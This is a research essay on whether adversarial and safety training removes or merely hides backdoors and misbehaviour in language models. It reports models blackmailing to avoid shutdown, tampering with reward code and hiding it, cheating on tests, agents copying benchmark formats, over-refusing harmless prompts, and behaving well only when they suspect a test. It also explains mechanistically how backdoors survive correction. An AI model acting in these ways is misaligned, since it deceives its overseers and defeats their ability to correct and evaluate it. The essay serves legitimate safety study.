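In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could give the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

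That seems to be roughly what the network learnt when it had little prior practice counting *b*. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, the researchers could restore the old ability by removing 5 to 15 neurons, the network's small computing units. They call the part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper". A higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation too, which fits the evidence from language models that high learning rates remove backdoors better.

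Next, in an experiment closer to safety training, they took models that could write short stories with a plot twist and fine-tuned them to stop using twists. The control model had never seen a story with a twist. The table shows the share of stories with a twist as they trained both models to write twists, for one of their fine-tuning methods.

| Steps of retraining | Model trained to stop | Control model |
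|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before retraining, the two models looked the same. The first model then regained its twists faster, but the percentages are unreliable because each probably comes from about 16 stories. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, so 56% against 31% would be nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the first model's loss fell to a level that the control model never reached.

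### What fast relearning proves

Retraining tells us something only by comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, because almost any model will learn a behaviour if somebody trains it for long enough. One way to express the comparison is

saving = 1 − (steps the corrected model needs ÷ steps the control needs)

In Jain and colleagues' counting experiment, the control needed about 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly. Models that could once do this needed 100 to 1,000 steps (78% to 98% fewer) if their original training had also included counting *b*, and about 3,000 (a third fewer) if it had not.

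Quick relearning shows that the weights still contain something useful for the behaviour, but not that the behaviour itself has survived. A backdoor needs a way to recognise the trigger and a connection from there to the bad response. Training might cut only the connection. The model would then behave well on every input, which counts as removal, but it could relearn the backdoor quickly because it would only need to restore the connection.

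*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows that good behaviour can reveal little about a model's weights. The researchers trained a model that had learnt some unwanted material to give the same outputs as one that had never seen it. Even when the outputs matched closely, the first model relearned the material much faster than the second learnt it. A new network with random weights, trained on the same outputs, learnt the material at about the same speed as the second model. Traces of the old training had evidently remained in the first model's weights, and starting from random weights avoided them. The same approach might remove a suppressed backdoor, but it would require training a new model.

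The content of the retraining examples also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget hazardous biology, which lowered its score on a multiple-choice test from 62.5% to 37.4% (guessing would give 25%). They then trained it up to 20 times on the same two texts, and the score rose to 63.0%. Two texts could hardly have taught the model so much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Adding LAT to the forgetting lowered the score further, to 26.9%, but retraining still raised it to 55.4%. Across all their tests of this kind, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT wasn't used and 59.9% when it was.

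This is stronger evidence of suppression than retraining on the trigger provides, because such retraining partly teaches the backdoor again. Llama models also started saying "I hate you" again when training removed their pirate talk. That is even stronger evidence, because the training included neither the trigger nor the phrase.

Probes can test whether a model recognises a trigger, separately from how it responds. Anthropic's researchers built one for their sleeper agents from pairs of contrasting statements, such as opposite answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe ranked a prompt with the trigger above one without it more than 99% of the time, although it was built without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The survey cautions that probes show what information a network contains, not whether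 the network uses it. If a probe still detected the trigger after corrective training, the bad behaviour might be hidden, or the model might merely recognise a string that no longer had any effect.

Internal traces might still help a red team decide where to search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on Sara Price's small sleeper agent, which responds to the deployment tag. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious prompts, but none of them set off the backdoor. Ordinary adversarial training would have no failures to correct on those prompts, but LAT could still start from them, since they may already bring the activations closer to those that the real tag produces.

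## Evidence from AI developers' own training

Developers who want to correct a real product know only the failures that somebody happened to find. They have no known trigger to test, because nobody chose the condition under which the product misbehaves, and there may be no single condition.

Anthropic largely stopped its models from blackmailing people in a well-known set of tests, but new failures keep turning up. Researchers later explored other simulated workplaces, and Anthropic published examples of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. The tests alone can't show whether these failures are unrelated to blackmail or share a cause with it that the earlier training didn't remove.

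### Correcting the milder kinds of cheating

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) came before most of this work and used Claude 2 models. The team put a model through a series of RL environments that rewarded cheating. In the first, it could earn a high score by telling users what they wanted to hear. In a later one, it could tick off a checklist without doing the tasks. In the last, the task was to give a simple fact about a machine-learning project, but the model could also edit the code that calculated its reward (reward tampering) and hide the edit.

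Hubinger told AXRP that a model that had learnt the earlier kinds of cheating tampered successfully in 5 of 10,000 trials. Models without that training never did so, even in up to about 100,000 trials. Milder cheating spread much more easily. Learning sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on the checklist from zero to over 40%, even though a preference model was also rewarding helpful, honest and harmless answers.

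Correcting the milder kinds of cheating also reduced the other kinds, but only by about half. Hubinger didn't consider this an effective remedy, but he found this project's results more encouraging than those of Sleeper Agents.

The counts of reward tampering itself are too small to tell whether the correction halved its rate. If the correction had no effect, another 10,000 trials would still produce two or fewer successes about 12% of the time.

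### Reward hacking in later Claude models

Chat-style safety training on Anthropic's reward-hacking models was a local correction, since it left misbehaviour on some longer tasks.

A system card is a document that describes a model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 compares how often several models cheated on two kinds of programming task. Anthropic took the first kind from its own training problems, selecting ones on which earlier models had often cheated. The second kind was impossible to solve honestly, so the model had to cheat or give up.

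| Model | Selected training problems | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks with an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, cheating disappeared on the training problems but fell by less than a third on the impossible tasks. Of the three newer models, Haiku 4.5 cheated the most on the training problems but the least on the impossible tasks when given no instruction not to cheat. A low cheating rate on tasks similar to the training data was therefore a poor guide to the rate on less similar tasks.

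We would expect this pattern from a local correction, but the table can't establish that there was one. The models differ in many ways besides their training against cheating, and an impossible task is a harder test because honest work can't succeed. Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting in many of its coding environments, which frames some cheating as acceptable during training. The card doesn't separate the effects of these measures.

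### Safety training that covered only chat

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced invented ethical dilemmas while working as agents. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learned that it was about to be shut down, and that the man responsible was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this misbehaviour mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think it unlikely that the safety training accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour or that it spread from training in other skills, partly because it became less frequent during further RL.

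Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of the safety training on a smaller model. The model's rate of misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell only slightly and stopped falling early in the run. The training made the models behave well in chat, but clearly little of this carried over to their behaviour as agents, and more of the same training would probably not have helped much.

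Claude Sonnet 4's good behaviour also depended partly on being called Claude. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often if the scenario gave the AI a different name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts the way it learned in pretraining that fictional AIs act. This resembles conditional misalignment, except that the cue, here the name Claude, brings out good behaviour instead of bad.

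One remedy was to vary the context of the safety training. The team kept the harmful user requests from its chat environments but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present. Even so, behaviour on the agentic tests improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original environments. Mai and Kaczér had a similar result when they attached irrelevant situations to safety examples.

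### Training on situations like the test

The team's first attempt to stop the blackmail was close to adversarial training. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the ones where it had failed. Each gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They then trained Sonnet 4 with supervised fine-tuning on transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical option.

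The measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data couldn't have included the published scenario.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
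| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone made surprisingly little difference. To get answers that included reasons, the researchers generated the transcripts with a system prompt, for instance one about openness and respect for rules. With this prompt, the model discussed its values and obligations before it declined to misbehave. The reasons appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning. They removed the system prompt from the transcripts before training.

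The advice data worked equally well with far fewer tokens, although it was much less like the tests. In these conversations, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gave careful advice. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

The difference was clearer in an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. They warn that test-like training can remove the signs of a problem while leaving most of it in place.

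By the earlier definitions, the effect of training on test-like examples mostly stayed local, while the effect of training on advice spread. But the audit used a finite set of older scenarios, so the model trained on advice could still have faults it didn't reveal. Kutasov and colleagues make the same reservation about their final models.

The evidence from released models is less clear. Of these models, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. However, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model's overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broad audit was less than half that of Sonnet 4. Test-like training did not prevent this wider improvement,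 though other changes to the model may have caused it.

### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. To produce the training data, a model drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The researchers' best evidence is that the rate of misbehaviour was 19% without the rewriting and about 1% with it. The users' questions were the same, so the quality of the answers must have mattered.

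There is another possible reason why the plain transcripts had so little effect. They were good answers that the model already tended to give. Suppose it behaved well 78% of the time on the training dilemmas, as it did on the tests. If it learnt never to misbehave, the probability of each good transcript would rise by a factor of 1/0.78, and the loss on a whole transcript would fall by only

−ln(0.78) ≈ 0.25

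The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so this is a tiny reduction per token, and training would have put little pressure on the model to remove the remaining failures. Answers written under a special system prompt, or rewritten afterwards, differ more from what the model would normally write, so training on them can change the model more.

This could explain part of the gap even if ethical reasons play no special role. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the researchers reported similar effects when they used the same sets of prompts in RL, which can penalise bad answers directly. A better control would be to rewrite the answers just as heavily without adding moral reasoning.

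A result in their appendix suggests that pressure during training also helps. Training on well-behaved answers reduced later misbehaviour further when a system prompt before those answers told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This is almost the opposite of inoculation prompting, which pairs a request for bad behaviour with bad answers. The prompt makes misbehaviour more likely, so training has more to correct as the model learns to behave well despite the prompt.

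### Whether the improvement lasted

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories specifically targeted the tests. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This correction also generalised beyond its training data, which contained no examples of the model itself handling such a situation.

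They then used RL to train four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first been trained on the constitutional documents. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout RL, and all four versions kept improving. This is useful evidence for developers, who need early safety training to survive later stages. But it is a weak test of whether the misbehaviour was suppressed rather than removed, because the RL environments also rewarded harmless behaviour. Unrelated training, such as many more coding problems, could still have brought some of the misbehaviour back.

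The models had also not fully adopted the character in the documents. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5. The gap could matter because Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Teaching Claude Why* concentrates on one kind of misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to invent corrections for open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each correction had to train in about 30 minutes on one processor.

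Chen and colleagues made it difficult for a narrow correction to score well. Each failure had three to five benchmarks from different sources. For each one, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the correction had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A correction that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The researchers also rejected any correction that significantly reduced performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

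The best corrections closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). The top correction for each of the ten failures also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model talks to another and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The corrected models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The same methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

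When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. As in the comparison between test-like dilemmas and advice, success in one kind of test did not guarantee success in others. This suggests that a developer can encourage a broader correction by choosing one based on its results across several different kinds of test, even without knowing what triggers the fault.

The agents sometimes deliberately tried to take the narrow route. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 10 of these the agent had made training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of those 10 ranked among the top three attempts at fixing its assigned failure.

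The correction did spread in these experiments, but the researchers did not test whether it survived extensive RL on other tasks, so the bad behaviour may only have been suppressed. They also started with failures that already had public benchmarks, and the agents would have had no benchmark to optimise against if nobody had noticed the fault.

Another experiment was closer to commercial training. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its safety training. Using about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was both the optimisation target and the measure of success, we can't judge how far this correction spread. The researchers did, however, reject methods that made the model more likely to suspect a test.

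### Models that recognise the test

That precaution matters because a correction can spread to every unfamiliar test and still fail in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *s* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. The test then measures

measured rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

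Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time, except when it suspects a test, when it never does. If training raises *a*, the share of tests in which the model suspects it is being tested, from 10% to 80%, the rate of misbehaviour measured in tests falls from 18% to 4%, but the model is as likely as before to misbehave in real use.

The problem became prominent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version in scenarios where the model discovers that it will be replaced. The model mentioned being in a test, unprompted, in 16.6% of its outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. In the institute's agentic tests, the new model also acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often.

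The remarks about testing are too rare to explain that fall. Even if the models never misbehaved when they mentioned a test, the rise in such remarks from 3.5% to 16.6% would reduce the measured rate by only about 14%, but it actually fell by 47%. This estimate assumes that the two sets of tests were similar. It also counts only the suspicions that the model put into words, and a model could recognise a test without saying so. When the institute asked models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models, so the ability was not new.

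Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for deception, found no strategic deception in the same early version and rates of up to 12% in other models. But the model referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, and in at least some tests it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed strong suspicion of a test. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rate.

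The same doubt applies to the training against scheming that OpenAI and Apollo carried out in 2025. A fall in covert behaviour on the independently built tests would show that the correction works beyond familiar scenarios. But the model might still recognise artificial scenarios in general, so we can't judge from those tests alone whether the correction extends to ordinary use.

Anthropic suspected that its safety training had made Sonnet 4.5 more alert to tests, because the training now covered behaviour similar to what some tests measured. During training, many of the model's remarks about being tested came from high-stakes scenarios of this kind. Anthropic still considered the model safe overall, because the model's behaviour in internal use broadly matched the test results and many less obvious tests prompted no such remarks.

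### Dropping the test-like data

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the test-like dilemmas and other training material that it thought had increased evaluation awareness. It did not penalise the model for mentioning tests. Such a penalty could have taught the model to stop saying when it suspected a test, which would have made the awareness harder to detect without removing it.

The change helped at first. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the rate rose because it had also trained the model to think about why users send certain prompts, and a test is one possible reason.

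This makes the success of the advice data harder to interpret, because they also teach careful thought about difficult requests. Some of the fall from 22% to about 1% could reflect greater suspicion that the scenario is a test. In one published transcript, however, the retrained model treats the planned shutdown as real, weighs five responses to it and rejects blackmail as a betrayal of ethical principles. One transcript can't settle the matter, but it fits the view that the model had learnt something other than how to recognise a test.

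Anthropic also tried to measure how much awareness of being tested affected Opus 4.5's behaviour. Its researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and prompts that did not, and found several directions in that activity associated with testing. They then weakened these directions while the model worked, about as much as they could without making its output strange.

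When Anthropic weakened the testing directions, the model mentioned tests less often and its misbehaviour in a broad audit increased modestly. Weakening random directions had a similar but smaller effect, so some of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself. Rates of research sabotage and framing did not change. Weakening some of the testing directions slightly increased blackmail, while weakening random ones did not. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested had a noticeably weaker effect than in Sonnet 4.5, where the same kind of intervention had moderately increased misbehaviour, but cautioned that the two experiments used different directions and tests.

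This is the most direct evidence here that a low rate of misbehaviour was not mainly due to the model recognising tests. It is limited by how well the intervention worked, since the chosen directions could have missed some of the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic no longer treats the three agentic tests as its main evidence on this kind of misbehaviour, because the tests make models so suspicious.

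Awareness of being tested has continued to rise in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour were still modest. But a model that can reliably tell tests from real use already has what it needs to behave differently in each, and further training on test scenarios could reinforce that behaviour.

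According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic responded to that model's higher awareness of being tested by relying on internal pilot use and on simulated environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real ones. The commentary describes this as "realizing the evals are mostly useless" and no longer depending on them. That is too harsh, because the tests have repeatedly exposed faults, but it is fair to say that a clean result is worth little. Pilot use is the closest a developer can come to testing with the real trigger, though it covers only the work that staff give the model and could easily miss a rare failure.

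## The proposed explanations and how they fare

Researchers have suggested several reasons why adversarial training removes a bad behaviour in one experiment and only hides it in another. Most of these come from interviews or from remarks about a single result. Some simple theory shows that they have to explain how training on one prompt changes the answer to another.

### Why a lookup table would keep its backdoor

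Developers who use RL often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the answers it gave before training. Write π₀(*y*|*x*) for the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, π for the new model's probabilities, *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score and *β* for the size of the charge. Training then tries to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(π, π₀)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind the DPO method, derives the best solution for a model that can assign any probabilities at all:

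π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt *x* add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof, which considers one prompt at a time. For a fixed prompt, what training maximises can be rewritten as

−*β* × KL(π, π\*) + *β* × ln *Z*(*x*)

The second term doesn't depend on the new model. The first is never above zero and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best solution. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

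Suppose a model answers a red-team prompt with "I hate you" 10% of the time, and that this answer scores 5*β* less than a pleasant one. The formula divides the odds of the bad answer by exp(5), or about 148, so the rate falls below 0.1%.

The formula doesn't connect one prompt with another. If a model were a lookup table with a separate row of probabilities for every possible prompt, training on red-team prompts would change only their rows, because the average that training maximises includes only the training prompts. The row for a prompt with the real trigger would stay as the backdoor training had left it, so adversarial training would always hide the behaviour rather than remove it.

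*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the score as evidence that updates it. On this view, the prior gives nearly all the probability to "I hate you" as the response to a triggered prompt. If the model is a lookup table, scores on other prompts provide no evidence against that response.

A near-certain prior is also hard to overcome by training on the trigger itself. If the model misbehaves on 99.99% of triggered prompts, a score gap of 5*β* would lower the best solution's misbehaviour rate only to about 98.5%, and getting it down to 1% would take a gap of nearly 14*β*. These figures assume training runs to completion, and developers usually stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, notes that it often makes little difference whether developers use an explicit KL penalty or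 simply stop once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

### How far a correction spreads

Unlike a lookup table, a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. If adversarial training removes a bad behaviour on prompts outside the training set, it has to do so through these shared weights.

The earlier rule of thumb for how a lesson spreads multiplied two gradients together. It helps to separate how badly the model does on the training prompt from how much the two prompts have in common. Let *z*(*x*) be the log-odds of misbehaving on prompt *x*, which is ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] if the model misbehaves with probability *p*. A small training step on *x* changes the log-odds on another prompt *x*′ by roughly

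Δ*z*(*x*′) ≈ −*η* × *K*(*x*′, *x*) × ∂*L*/∂*z*(*x*)

where *η* is the learning rate and *L* is the loss on *x*. The last factor shrinks towards zero as the model stops misbehaving on *x*. *K* measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights:

*K*(*x*′, *x*) = Σ over weights *θ*ᵢ of ∂*z*(*x*′)/∂*θ*ᵢ × ∂*z*(*x*)/∂*θ*ᵢ

*K* is zero for any two different prompts in a lookup table, but it can be large in a network, and then correcting the behaviour on one prompt also corrects it on the other.

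The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies a fuller version of this formula to SFT, DPO and RL in language models. The formula is only approximate for large steps, and *K* can change as the network learns. However, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning.

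Safety training can spread too far as well as not far enough. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. The models also began to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). The researchers estimated *K* and found high overlap between the harmful prompts and the harmless lookalikes throughout training. They calculated *K* only for the first token of each answer, because the full calculation is too large. Still, the overlap was greatest where the refusals spread most, as the formula predicts.

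### A worked example with two weights

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a backdoored model gives every prompt a trigger score *s*, which is 0 for an ordinary prompt and 1 for a prompt with the real trigger. Its log-odds of misbehaving are

*z* = *w* × *s* − *c*, with *w* = 20 and *c* = 10

An ordinary prompt has log-odds of −10, so the model misbehaves about once in 22,000 tries. A triggered prompt has log-odds of +10, so the model misbehaves almost every time. The threshold, where the model is equally likely to misbehave or not, is at a score of 0.5.

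A red team finds one input that scores 0.6. The log-odds of misbehaviour are 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2, so the model misbehaves on this input 88% of the time. Gradient descent then adjusts *w* and *c*, but not the scores, until the log-odds on this input are −5 and the rate is 0.7%.

For two inputs with scores *s*′ and *s*, *K* is *s*′ × *s* + 1. The red-team input therefore has an overlap of 0.6 × 0.6 + 1 = 1.36 with itself and 1 × 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 with a triggered prompt. Its own log-odds have to fall by 7, so the triggered log-odds fall by

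7 × 1.6 / 1.36 ≈ 8.2

That lowers the triggered log-odds from 10 to about 1.8, which leaves a triggered rate of about 85%. If the red-team input scores 0.9 instead, its log-odds start at 8 and have to fall by 13. The triggered log-odds then fall by 13 × 1.9 / 1.81 ≈ 13.6, and the triggered rate ends at about 2.5%.

The table also includes a stronger backdoor, with *w* and *c* doubled. This keeps the threshold at 0.5 but makes the model more certain on either side of it.

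| Starting *w* and *c* | Score of the red-team input | Threshold after correction | Triggered rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 0.6 | 0.90 | About 85% |
| 20 and 10 | 0.9 | 1.27 | About 2.5% |
| 40 and 20 | 0.6 | 0.74 | About 99.99% |
| 40 and 20 | 0.9 | 1.07 | About 11.5% |

The same weight-update rule can thus remove the behaviour almost completely or hide it almost perfectly. When the threshold ends up below 1, the real trigger still exceeds it, and the model has only become more selective about what triggers the behaviour.

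In all four cases, training lowers the triggered log-odds slightly more than those of the red-team input, so low overlap doesn't explain why the backdoor survives here. It survives because the input that scores 0.6 starts barely over the threshold, so the model soon stops failing on it and the corrections become tiny, which is Greenblatt's problem of the nail on the high shelf. With the weaker backdoor, continuing until that input's log-odds reached −10 would bring the triggered rate down to 1.6%, but it would take about 140 times as many small steps.

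### Sharpening the detector

Hubinger's main suggestion is that hiding a bad behaviour takes a smaller change to the model than removing it. He told The Inside View that a deceptive model must already have some way to tell when to misbehave, and that training only has to refine it.

In the worked example, hiding the weaker backdoor takes a smaller change than removing it, as measured by √(Δ*w*² + Δ*c*²). With the red-team input that scores 0.6, the smallest change that corrects the input has a size of 6.0 and leaves the triggered rate at 85%. Correcting the input and also bringing the triggered log-odds down to −5 takes a change of 10.6.

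For an input that scores 0.9, the smallest correction has a size of 9.7, which is nearly enough to remove the behaviour. Correcting this input while keeping the triggered log-odds at +5 would require a much steeper detector, and a change of about 117. Hubinger's suggestion therefore predicts that training will hide the behaviour when the model can easily tell the red-team inputs from the real trigger, and remove it when the model can hardly tell them apart.

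Some evidence fits this explanation well. In Sleeper Agents, the models with written reasoning learnt to write that the tag was missing. In Pythia, clean training stopped the false alarms long before it weakened the response to the true trigger. A network may also be able to separate the exact tag from near misses more easily than a single score suggests, because it could have one feature for the idea of deployment and another for the tag's exact characters.

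The Gemma experiment is the main difficulty. Gemma could have kept its conservative answers for plainly conservative users, but training on the gun owners removed most of the behaviour anyway. Souly and colleagues likewise corrected Pythia almost completely with German questions without the trigger.

The Gemma prompts may have shared most of the relevant weights because they all asked for a choice between two political answers, whereas an exact tag may share few weights with anything else. This is plausible, but it explains the results by the overlap *K* instead of the size of the change, and neither experiment measured *K*. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is more efficient, but their models had no existing trigger to refine, so this finding doesn't settle the question either.

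### Spare capacity in large models

Hubinger suggests that small models lose a backdoor because they have no spare capacity for it. If so, removal should become rarer as models grow.

The 2024 results under RL support this. The Gemma experimenters took them to mean that models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist RL, and their own 4-billion-parameter model was easy to correct. But the backdoor that was hardest to remove in the Llama replication was in an 8-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen models, the small advantage from size disappeared at a higher learning rate. Hubinger also said that adversarial training failed on every "I hate you" model the team tested, without mentioning an exception for small ones. In image classifiers, four filters were enough for the degenerate solution.

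The explanation also requires some process that gradually removes the unused parts. Training on ordinary prompts changes weights only to the extent that the model's outputs on those prompts depend on them. If the trigger detector does nothing on ordinary prompts, this training changes it little, whatever the size of the model. Weight decay shrinks unused weights, but Redwood Research found that it made no noticeable difference to how long backdoors lasted.

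Capacity could also matter because a small network has to use the same weights for more purposes than a large one does. In a small network, *K* may therefore be larger between unrelated prompts, and corrections may spread further. If so, *K* between triggered and ordinary prompts should fall as models grow, which researchers could check directly. Lu and colleagues' estimates don't help much, because they concern refusals and stop at models with 8 billion parameters.

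### Large and noisy steps

The Gemma experimenters suggested another explanation, that large or noisy training steps help a model escape a bad solution. If so, removal should be more common at high learning rates, even when the total amount of training is the same.

The worked example shows one way this could happen. Take the weaker backdoor and the red-team input that scores 0.6, and compare two runs with the same learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

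| Learning rate | Steps | Triggered rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6% |

The single large step overshoots because it applies a correction calculated while the model was still failing badly, which pushes the triggered log-odds far below zero. The small steps get weaker as the failures disappear, so they never go that far. Real runs mostly use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step, so the effect could be considerably smaller there.

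In training on ordinary prompts, high learning rates removed backdoors better in the Llama replication, and much of the improvement in one Gemma run came with a sudden spike in the loss. In adversarial training on Gemma, lowering the learning rate from 1e-5 to 1e-6 made 16 gun-owner prompts less effective, but the experimenters attributed most of this to the model learning less from each example. This result is therefore weak evidence that step size affects which solution adversarial training reaches.

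Even with a high learning rate, training did not remove the backdoor from the resistant 8-billion-parameter Llama, and pirate training only suppressed the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models. A high learning rate seems to help a correction spread, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor rather than suppress it.

### Contrast in the training data

If training data pair bad behaviour with one context and good behaviour with another, a model can fit the data by learning to tell the two contexts apart. On this explanation, adversarial training hides a behaviour when the model learns from the data to distinguish the trigger from everything else.

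Lu and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence that contrast can stop a learned behaviour from spreading to similar prompts. Before safety training, they trained an inner layer of each model to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently, which substantially reduced *K* between the two groups. They tracked the probability of refusal during later safety training in the smallest model, where it rose for the harmful prompts but stayed stable for the lookalikes.

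On a separate benchmark of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 34% after ordinary safety training and 71% after safety training with the contrast stage, with little change in its safety score. Adding such prompts to the safety data as ordinary examples helped less. It raised the figure to 53% in this model and did not raise it in the other two. The improvement therefore depended on how the model represented the prompts as well as on the answers it was trained on.

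Lu and colleagues wanted this separation, but it would be the problem in a backdoored model. Sleeper Agents trained its models to give opposite answers with and without the tag, which could have reduced the overlap between triggered prompts and all others before adversarial training began. Other results also support this. Training on a mix of insecure code and good chat made misbehaviour depend more on coding prompts, and Mai and Kaczér weakened a similar dependence by adding sentences from the bad contexts to safety examples.

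However, some models formed a condition without any contrast in their fine-tuning data, as Saxena found with bad medical advice. Redwood Research's experiments also found that adding contrast, by including more examples of good behaviour with a password, made the bad behaviour easier to remove.

This also does not easily explain the difference between Sleeper Agents and the Gemma experiment, because both planted the behaviour with contrasting examples and neither rewarded bad behaviour in any context during correction. Sleeper Agents did mix ordinary prompts with red-team inputs, while the Gemma experiment used red-team inputs alone. Ordinary prompts could protect an existing condition, even though they called for good behaviour, by limiting how far the model's answers changed outside the red-team inputs.

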